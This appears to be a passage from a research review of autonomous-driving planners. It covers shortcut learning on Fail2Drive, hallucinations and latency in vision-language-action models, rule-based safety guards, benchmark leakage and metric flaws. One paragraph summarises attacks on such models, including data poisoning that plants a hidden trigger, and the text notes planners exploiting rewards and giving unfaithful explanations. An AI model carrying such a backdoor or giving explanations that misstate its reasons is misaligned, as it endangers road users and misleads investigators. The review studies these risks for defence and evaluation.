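| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Under noise, CaRL lost at most 8 per cent of its score in any test, while PlanTF lost about half of its score on nuPlan. Drifting noise did more damage than independent noise, even though the settings used made it only about half as strong at any given moment. A planner can correct a brief disturbance at the next step, but a persistent one carries the car away from the situations in the recordings. In one example, Diffusion Planner slowly left the centre of its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic. Neither its diffusion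 design nor its training on artificially shifted positions prevented this.

In Canevaro and colleagues' results, noise lowered every planner's score less in the new cities than on nuPlan, both in points and as a share of the score, though they write that noise compounds the difficulty of the new cities. The drop was probably smaller there because a serious violation already sets a scenario's score to zero, and noise can't lower it further.

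### The price of rewards and rules

CaRL's results are the best evidence here for reinforcement learning, but they come from a single planner. Its rewards also resemble the benchmark's scoring, so its training was closer to the test than that of the imitation planners, which learned to match human paths. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not separate its effect from the other possible explanations. The noise tests suggest that this similarity does not fully explain CaRL's results. PLUTO and CaRL started within 1 point of each other on nuPlan, under the same scoring rules, and drifting noise then lowered PLUTO's score by 29 points and CaRL's by 7. CaRL practises recovering from its own mistakes during training and PLUTO does not, which better explains that gap.

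Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, because a planner has to try many actions to find good ones. Developers also have to write a reward that the planner cannot exploit. The planner practises in a simulator, so it can learn to cut in too closely if the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones. CaRL avoided collisions in 89.3 per cent of scenarios when the other vehicles followed recorded movements, but in 84.4 per cent when they could react, so safety in one kind of traffic does not guarantee safety in another.

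Rules are easier to inspect than learned behavior, and the rule-based PDM-Closed does not depend on recordings that cover every situation. But rule-based planners need long tuning and drive cautiously. In one scenario, most of the planners waited behind parked vehicles, while CaRL used the opposite lane to pass them. Waiting is often safe, but a stationary car can block an ambulance or lead other drivers to overtake dangerously. Rules can also be wrong in ways that nobody notices until a crash, as in Tempe.

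In a hybrid planner, rules check or adjust a learned path. PLUTO, which works this way, had fewer collisions than the two pure imitation planners in both kinds of traffic, although the rules may not explain the whole difference because the learned parts differ too. Its score of 11.9 in Sindelfingen shows the limit of this approach, since rules can reject a dangerous path but can't make the car progress if the learned part offers no good alternative. The rules also depend on the predictor. If it wrongly forecasts that a pedestrian will stop at the kerb, a path through the place where the person is about to step will pass the check.

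## End-to-end and language-based driving models in unfamiliar scenes

The planners tested in German cities received the true position of every object. An end-to-end model works from sensor data instead, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model adds a language model trained on data that covers far more of the world than any driving dataset. Supporters expect both designs to handle unfamiliar scenes better, and several groups tested whether they do in 2026.

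### The arguments for and against

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, give the main argument for joint training. In a modular system, errors build up from one module to the next, and improving each module separately does not optimise overall driving. A jointly trained planner can also use details that a labelled bounding box leaves out.

Models with a pretrained language or vision-language component may have a further advantage over other driving models in unfamiliar scenes, because pretraining on images and text from the internet may have covered a horse-drawn carriage or a fallen tree even if the driving data did not. Hu and colleagues add that such models can follow spoken instructions and give written reasons for their decisions.

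If an end-to-end model outputs only a path, an engineer cannot tell whether it missed a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly. A model that writes text can invent an object or a reason. Training perception and planning together does nothing to prevent shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. For example, if every obstruction in the data has traffic cones around it, the rule "change lanes at cones" works as well in training as "change lanes when something is in the way". Causal confusion is a closely related error, as with the planner that brakes when the brake light is on.

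### Fail2Drive's paired routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses the CARLA simulator to test whether driving models rely on shortcuts. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly reuse scenarios from training, so a model can score well by memorising them. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, with an average route length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic conditions, but one follows standard CARLA and the other introduces a change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

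The researchers ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert, each with three random seeds. The success rate is the share of routes a model completes cleanly.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion (VLA) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
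| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo (VLA) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

In unfamiliar scenes, the seven learned models lost an average of 22.8 per cent of their success rate, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, the two learned models that did best on familiar routes, lost the most. Orion's loss was small, but it failed almost half of even the familiar routes.

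Despite its pretraining, SimLingo's performance fell more in unfamiliar scenes than that of TransFuser++, a model without a language component. The two models also differ in their sensors and training, so the comparison does not show whether pretraining helps.

Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the scenarios into four groups and examined the four strongest learned models more closely. Their combined score was the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score reduced for infractions.

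| What the car has to do | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out an action that training rarely showed | Wait at a fully blocked road | −54% |
| Steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | Pass a car parked at an odd angle | −34% |
| Slow down for an unfamiliar object or sign | Stop for a pig | −7% |
| Ignore something irrelevant | Drive past roadworks in another lane | −4% |

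The models' ability to brake for something ahead transferred fairly well to new objects. It worked better for deer and zebras than for pigs and crocodiles, probably because long legs make an animal look more like a pedestrian. HiP-AD tended to place its bounding box around the animals' legs.

### A blocked road and a painted wall

In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7 per cent of its combined score, while PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent. TransFuser++ still did not stop reliably, and in one example it detected the vehicle ahead but planned a path into it at full speed.

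In another scenario, a large wall stands across the road, and in four out of five cases the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero. In one example, SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and identified a car in the picture.

The picture cannot be the only reason the models failed, because their score of zero means they also failed at the remaining wall, which is plain brick. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever its colours, and PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images. The models had apparently learned to stop for particular kinds of object rather than for anything blocking the road.

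Experiments with roadworks identified some of the cues the models relied on. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones but left the large warning sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because cones stand in a similar place in CARLA's roadworks. When the researchers built obstacles from unfamiliar objects, TransFuser++ scored 23 and the other three models scored about 12, even though the obstacles were plainly visible in the sensor data.

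SimLingo did especially badly when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. Its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87 per cent of cases. Its text often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' example, the model slowed down but did not identify the pedestrians and eventually hit them.

A lower driving score does not always mean more dangerous driving. When stickers or snow partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. The car still stopped, but further from the line than CARLA's rules allow.

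### What PlanT 2.0's failure implies

PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of objects, so missed detections cannot explain its fall of 27 percentage points. Part of the weakness must lie in its planning. The rule-based expert also used true simulator data and succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the changed routes, so the scenes were solvable with that information.

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing expert, PDMLite, specifically to handle the new scenarios, so its small loss is not evidence that rules generalise better than learned planners. A fairer comparison would use the original PDMLite. In the German-city tests, where nobody had prepared the planners for the new streets, the rule-based PDM-Closed lost almost half its score.

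Perception still caused some failures in the models that used sensors. TransFuser++ output no box for some large obstacles that its lidar had clearly measured. For cars parked at unusual angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted CARLA's standard angle, yet sometimes avoided the car anyway. These cases and the full-speed path into a detected vehicle weaken the case for intermediate outputs as a safeguard, because the path may not depend on the boxes an engineer can inspect.

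### How far the results carry over to real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for real roads. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful for a model trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because the graphics look unfamiliar.

The models learned from a simulator with few kinds of objects and layouts, which makes shortcuts easy to learn. A company with a large fleet will have recorded roadworks with many arrangements of cones and signs, so its models may not depend on any single arrangement. The size of the drop in CARLA is therefore weak evidence about commercial cars. Their models could still learn shortcuts, since real data also contain cues that nearly always occur together.

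The pairing is also imperfect because the familiar routes matched to the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane contain no hazard. The drop therefore combines the effect of an unfamiliar scene with the added difficulty of handling any hazard. Results for single classes are also rough, because 100 pairs spread over 17 classes leave about six pairs for each.

Newer models score higher but still lose a similar share of their score on changed routes. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists results from the public leaderboard in July 2026. BridgeDrive succeeded on 75.0 per cent of the changed routes, about 14 percentage points more than TransFuser++. Its combined score was 16.1 per cent lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, almost the same as the average loss of 16.3 per cent for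 the first seven models.

### What the surveys say about VLAs, and what researchers have measured

Hu and colleagues warn that a vision-language-action (VLA) model may justify a wrong decision with a confident but false explanation. Xu and colleagues count invented content and misread instructions among the unresolved safety problems. Neither survey reports how often these errors occur in driving. SimLingo's invented cars and cyclists are a documented case, but they come from one model in a simulator.

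A model's written explanation can also fail to match its decision. According to Hu and colleagues, the model generates the explanation as another output, which does not faithfully reflect what caused the action. If the explanation says the car is slowing for a cyclist, the car may be slowing for another reason. This is a serious objection to using such text as evidence in a crash investigation, though the survey does not measure how often text and action disagree.

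In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured whether generating text changes how well a vision-language-action model drives. They ran SimLingo repeatedly on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, with and without its text. The text improved driving on 14.5 per cent of the routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest.

The team then trained a very small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should generate text. This raised the success rate from 67.3 to 76.2 per cent. With a network trained for a different VLA, the rate rose only to 71.6 per cent, which suggests that how much generating text helps depends on the model as well as the scene.

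Delay is easier to measure. Hu and colleagues say that safety-critical use requires a response within 50 milliseconds and that this requirement has not been met. In Ling and colleagues' tests, SimLingo took 1,397 milliseconds per frame when it always generated text and 550 when it did so selectively. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in the longer time and almost 8 in the shorter one. Even the shorter delay would use up all the spare distance in the example of the pedestrian behind a van. These times probably include some of the simulator's own work, since HiP-AD, which generates no text, took 800 milliseconds. A production car would also run software optimised for its own computer.

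The driving scores do not account for this delay. Ling and colleagues' speed figures imply that the simulation advanced 0.05 seconds per frame, however long the model took to respond. A model that needs more than a second to respond can therefore avoid a pedestrian in the simulation whom it would hit on a real road.

The surveys' coverage of attacks consists mainly of warnings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covers robots in general, with driving as one of six areas of use. It describes attacks through camera images, the wording of instructions and the robot's readings of its own state. An attacker can also plant examples in the training data so that a hidden trigger later causes a chosen action. Defences have to be fast, because a slow check can make a correct decision useless, and one bad action can lead to further errors.

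These are sound reasons to expect a driving VLA to have more points of attack than a camera-only detector, but they do not establish how often an attack would succeed. In tests of sign attacks on commercial cars, success against research models was a poor predictor of success against products, which is a reason for caution here.

Xu and colleagues conclude that deploying these models directly, without safeguards, remains difficult. They favour a dual system, in which the language model supplies intentions or rules to another planner.

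### Vision-language models under glare and blur

A VLA also depends on how well its vision-language model copes with poor images. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models. They altered driving images to simulate glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens, then asked the models questions about the scenes. Alpamayo is a driving VLA from the chipmaker Nvidia, and DriveFusionQA is a model specialised in driving questions. The other three are general models. These are the accuracies on 1,117 questions about scenes from the nuScenes dataset, which ask for instance how many objects of a certain kind are present:

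| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Covered lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

Glare reduced the performance of the three general models most, while a covered lens had the largest effect on Alpamayo. None of the models did well even on clean images. DriveFusionQA's small gains on damaged images are hard to explain as better vision. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

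Under glare, Qwen's accuracy fell from 42 to 30 per cent, but its confidence did not fall with it. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed above 90 per cent. A system that relied on low confidence to detect errors would have had little warning.

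On questions from French driving-theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 percentage points when the images were damaged. This may be due more to the questions than to the models, since the questions are multiple-choice, with two to four options, and knowledge of traffic rules may be enough to answer some of them. Mammen and colleagues think the models still made some use of the damaged images. Asking the same questions without images would help check this.

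The team also tried a method that uses a model's own attention values to emphasise the relevant parts of an image. On the nuScenes questions under glare, it raised Qwen's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, less than half of the accuracy lost to glare, and lowered LLaVA's by 2.4 points. On the theory questions, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by about 7 points but made its calibration worse. The method usually added less than a second, but in one case it added 3 seconds, far too long for a moving car. All of these tests measure answers to questions, so they don't show how much glare would change the path Alpamayo plans.

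### Rules that override an unsafe command

One response to learned models that can fail without any sign of uncertainty is to check their commands against rules. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attached a rule-based guard to TransFuser v6, a newer model from the TransFuser line, without retraining it. The guard checks each command just before the car carries it out. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed.

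The braking rules rest on the highest speed from which the car can still stop within the distance $d$ to a hazard, if it brakes at a rate $a$:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2ad}$$

A car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 12 metres from a speed of up to 13.9 metres per second, or 50 km/h. If the car is going faster, the guard replaces the model's command with the closest one the rules allow, which means less throttle or more braking. The rule for obstacles adds a margin for the delay before the brakes act.

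| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on Fail2Drive's changed routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success on Fail2Drive's familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

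The gain on the changed routes is large for a method that needs no training. Part of it may not be due to the guard, because the results without the guard come from the public leaderboard rather than a new run by the same team. The collision counts are also small. If the rates refer to 100 changed routes with three seeds each, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions only from 14 to 10.

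The guard increases failures on familiar roads, where most driving takes place. On Bench2Drive, the share of failed routes rose from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should distinguish a cautious stop from a crash, which seems right. But stopping is not always safe. In one of their examples, the model plans a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard cannot propose another route, so it can only stop the car.

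The guard also depends on what the model and the sensors detect. Radar can detect a solid object without identifying it, which let the guard stop the car in front of a painted wall. If neither the camera nor the radar detects a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule won't trigger. Real radar also picks up echoes from manhole covers and overhead signs, so braking for every solid echo would probably cause more false alarms on real roads than in CARLA.

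### Trajectory checkers

Other methods intervene earlier, after the model has planned a path but before the car starts to follow it. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) modifies DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner that refines noisy versions of typical paths. It adds training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly. During driving, the system also generates slight variations of the planner's top-ranked path, adds the second- and third-ranked paths, and selects the safest using a map and the predicted positions of other road users.

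In tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes, the number of zero scores fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146 scenes. A path scores zero if it leads to a collision, leaves the drivable area or departs from the intended direction.

Nearly all of this improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Zero scores for leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while all other zero scores fell only from 205 to 186. A map shows where the road ends but can't predict where a pedestrian will walk. The method also assumes that the map is correct and that the car's position is known to within a fraction of a lane.

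A learned checker needs no such map. *DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that receives the planned path, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and images from four cameras. The network estimates whether the path needs correcting and, if so, shifts it towards what a human would have driven. On a desktop graphics card, it takes 80 milliseconds per path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre.

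DriveVer raised the NAVSIM scores of four planners by 0.1 to 0.9 points out of 100, mainly because the vehicles drove further along the route. Scores for keeping a safe time to collision fell slightly for all four planners, and scores for avoiding at-fault collisions fell for two. The results are therefore weak evidence that the checker makes driving safer. The checker also relies on camera images, so glare could hide a pedestrian from both it and the planner.

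### Training on failures

Developers can also collect a model's failures and train on them. In He and colleagues' comparison, ELF-VLA, which was trained this way, scored 91.0 on NAVSIM without the checker. AdaThinkDrive, a similar VLA, scored 90.3, and the planner DrivoR scored 93.7. The models differ in too many other ways for these scores to show the effect of training on failures.

Choosing the failures is a problem in itself. Xu and colleagues propose to rank each scenario $s$ by a value

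$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)$$

where $R$ is the physical danger, $U$ is the model's uncertainty and $D$ is the distance from the existing training data. The weights $w$ set the importance of each part. The ranking has to change as the model improves, since a scenario that it has mastered is no longer worth much.

This proposal for organising training ranks scenarios partly by the model's estimated uncertainty, which can be too low when the model is overconfident. If a model confidently followed a nonexistent cyclist, its estimated uncertainty would be low, so the scenario could rank low unless its danger or rarity raised it. A simulator partly avoids this problem because it records every collision, whether or not the model detected the object the vehicle hit.

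Fail2Drive includes tools for making new scenarios and an expert that can demonstrate how to drive them. Training a model on roadworks without cones could remove one shortcut but leave others. Researchers could train a model on some of the 17 scenario classes and test it on the rest to find out whether it had learned to stop for any blocked road. Fail2Drive's rules exclude a model trained this way from its leaderboard, so this test would have to be a separate experiment.

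## Why good test scores do not establish safety

Most of the evidence so far consists of scores on shared datasets and simulators. Researchers publish these scores to compare models, but a developer could also use them to argue that a car is safe enough to drive. That argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The test data represent the roads the car will use.
2. The labels are right.
3. The metric reflects danger.
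4. The model's errors do not change what it meets next.
5. The sample is large enough to reveal rare failures.

### Test scenes on familiar streets

A test set can misrepresent the road if it is too similar to the training data, a problem called leakage. Driving datasets are prone to leakage because the recording cars pass the same places many times. The developers of nuScenes kept each recorded sequence within one set but did not separate the sets by location. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80 per cent of nuScenes validation samples and 85 per cent of its test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

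Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how overlap between training and test locations affects planning scores on NAVSIM, the benchmark behind the DriveSafer and DriveVer results. In the original split, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers made a new split that assigned whole districts to either training or testing, which reduced this share to 0.2 per cent. They trained four planners on each split and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The original training set often included other drives past the same spots, while the new one did not.

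| Planner | Average score, places often seen in training | Average score, new places | Zero scores, places often seen | Zero scores, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of the different training data alone. The other three models lost 3.4 to 6.1 points. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places where an original training drive had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

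The planners' internal maps also suggest memorization. DiffusionDrive, trained on the original division of the data, mapped road surface hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible road surface. The overlap with the true map was 0.654 for hidden surface and 0.659 for visible surface. After training on separate districts, these figures fell to 0.480 and 0.538.

One result suggests that memory of a city may not always raise a planner's score. Löwens and colleagues, whom Poh and colleagues cite, removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that includes re-rendered scenes. When Poh's team repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Because the two experiments used different planners and scenes, it remains unclear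 whether memory also helps in re-rendered scenes.

Memorising streets can help a robotaxi that serves the same districts every day, at least until roadworks change the road layout. But a test score on memorised streets is misleading when a developer uses it to predict performance in another city, or as proof that the model can interpret an unfamiliar road from its camera images.

Removing near-duplicate images does not solve this. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that finds such pairs by comparing compact fingerprints of the images, but the method could easily miss the same junction recorded at another hour. Developers can also leak information from a hidden test set by submitting many models and keeping the best. Abrecht and colleagues note that this practice can make the measured performance unreliable. If 20 models are equally good and chance shifts their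 measured scores with a standard deviation of about one point, the one with the highest score will appear, on average, 1.9 points better than it is.

### Wrong labels

Label errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 20 of them, all half hidden. A detector trained on labels from the same annotators may treat such people as background. If it misses those 20 and another 10, the test gives a miss rate of 10 in 980, or about 1 per cent, when the true rate is 3 per cent. If a better detector finds those 20, the test counts them as false alarms.

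Abrecht and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who built a tool for finding label errors and found several types in both public and private datasets. Planning tests have similar problems. ST-P3, an early end-to-end planner that later papers often use as a baseline, trained and tested on partly incorrect paths, according to Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

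Even with correct labels, a test can report collisions that never happened. A common nuScenes test places objects on a grid of half-metre squares and checks whether the planned path overlaps them. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, ran the recorded human drives through this test, which counted about 2 per cent as collisions although the car had hit nothing. With squares of 0.6 metres, the share rose to 3 per cent. Two planners they compared had collision rates of 0.19 and 0.14 per cent, a difference of two or three scenes out of 4,819, so a few misjudged scenes could reverse their order.

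### A distant car and a near pedestrian

Average precision has no term for distance, so a missed car 80 metres away can lower a detector's score as much as a missed pedestrian 10 metres ahead. A safety-weighted metric gives each object $i$ a weight $w_i$ for how much a miss would matter. If $m_i$ is 1 for a missed object and 0 for a detected one, the weighted miss rate is

$$M_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

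At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to brake hard to a stop, and travels another 7 metres if the software and brakes take half a second to respond. A simple metric could therefore give pedestrians within 19 metres a weight of 1 and those further away a weight of 0.05. Here are two imagined detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 100 near pedestrians | 2 | 20 |
| Missed, of 900 distant pedestrians | 98 | 60 |
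| Ordinary miss rate | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Weighted miss rate | 4.8% | 15.9% |

B scores better on the ordinary rate, even though it misses ten times as many of the people the car could be about to hit. Counting a distant pedestrian as 0.05 of a near one is a judgement, but the conclusion does not depend much on it, because B comes out ahead only if that weight is above 0.47.

Distance alone is still a crude measure. Braking from 100 km/h takes 48 metres, so the weights have to change with speed. A child 40 metres away running towards the lane may matter more than an adult 10 metres away walking off along the pavement. Abrecht and colleagues describe work by Lyssenko and colleagues, who built a test set from pedestrian interactions relevant to the car and measured how unstable the detections were from frame to frame.

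NAVSIM applies a similar idea to planned paths. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its score as

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5E}{12}$$

$N$ measures collisions that are the car's fault, and $D$ measures whether the car leaves the drivable area. Both are 1 for a clean path, and a violation can set the whole score to zero. $T$ stands for a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $E$ for progress. A clean path with 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 0.92, and the same path with an unsafe time to collision scores 0.50.

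Averaging the scores over scenes then hides much of what the formula reveals. DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 out of 100, but Sural and Rajkumar counted 653 scenes with a score of zero, or one in 19. In the new places in Poh's test, about one scene in nine scored zero.

Developers can also improve a metric while increasing a danger it does not measure. UniAD, a camera-based planner, has an optional last step that moves its planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the share of paths that crossed a kerb from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent. The usual metrics for the nuScenes driving dataset did not count kerb crossings.

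### Planning without looking at the road

Zhai and colleagues built a small network whose only inputs are the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It receives no images or lidar data. On nuScenes, its planned path deviated from the human driver's by 0.29 metres on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's.

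The inputs contain some information about the path the network has to predict. The command is "left" whenever the recorded car moves more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds, and the recent path comes from a human driver who could see the road. Li and colleagues removed the recent path, kept the other inputs, and called the resulting network Ego-MLP. They compared it with two camera-based planners and with driving straight on.

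| Planner | Images | Car's own motion | Average error | Collisions | Paths crossing a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.9% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.8% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.5% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.9% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.6% |

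A planner can score this well without images because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving, where the next three seconds usually resemble the last few. Simply predicting that the car will continue straight at constant speed gives a lower average error than both camera-based planners when those planners do not receive the car's motion.

The team also gave VAD blank images, and its object detection failed completely. Collisions rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and kerb crossings from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent, so the images had helped VAD avoid both. The average error barely reflected this, rising only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Li and colleagues conclude that planning was largely unaffected, but the increases in collisions and kerb crossings suggest that it became less safe. VAD still depended far more on its speed reading, and a false reading of zero raised its average error to 6.16 metres.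 *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports the same dependence, with an increase of more than 800 per cent in VAD's error.

NAVSIM separates such planners much better. A network without sensors scores about 65 there, more than 20 points below DiffusionDrive.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

In all of these tests, the planner's path has no effect on what happens next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the same planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, both with and without that effect. The simulator supplied the true positions of other road users, so no planner had to detect them. Scores run from 0 to 100.

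| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

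PDM-Open has the best open-loop score although it receives no information about other road users, only the centre line of the route and the car's own motion. In one of the paper's examples, its small errors build up until the car leaves the road. In the same scene, IDM, a car-following rule more than 20 years old, stays on the road but takes a different lane from the human driver, and the distance between the two lanes lowers its open-loop score.

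An open-loop score may have little to do with how a car drives, as the planner PDM-Hybrid shows. Planners in nuPlan output a path for the next eight seconds, but the simulated car's controller uses only the first two before a new path replaces it. PDM-Hybrid keeps the rule-based path for those two seconds and uses a network to adjust the remaining six. This raises the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drives.

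The comparison is limited evidence that rule-based planners drive better than neural networks. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that a version of IDM also controls the simulated traffic, which may favour planners that make the same assumptions. IDM also scores highest of the first four planners in recorded traffic, but only 3 points above PlanCNN. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own, and it lost almost half its score in the *Shift & Drift* tests.

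Newer open-loop metrics predict closed-loop results better than plain distance error does. Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners that other teams had tested both open-loop and on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA benchmark. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. For plain distance error, a perfect predictor would give −1, because lower error is better. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 across seven planners, but the values they list give only −0.14, and both correlations are too weak to be useful.

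The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for progress. One reason is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference between them to rank. Another may be that the closed-loop score is an imperfect measure of safety. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50. Under one of two sets of scoring rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70, so two of these penalties multiply it by 0.49 and lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

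Open-loop tests are still useful inside a company. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as one family of models received more data and computing, although the relationship did not hold across different designs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. Guan and colleagues ask for at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic, since closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and the controller.

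### Miles without a death

Driving on real roads avoids most of these problems, because the road supplies the situations and a crash needs no metric. The difficulty is the number of miles. If a car has a probability $p$ of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, a developer needs enough miles for that chance to be at most 5 per cent:

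$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

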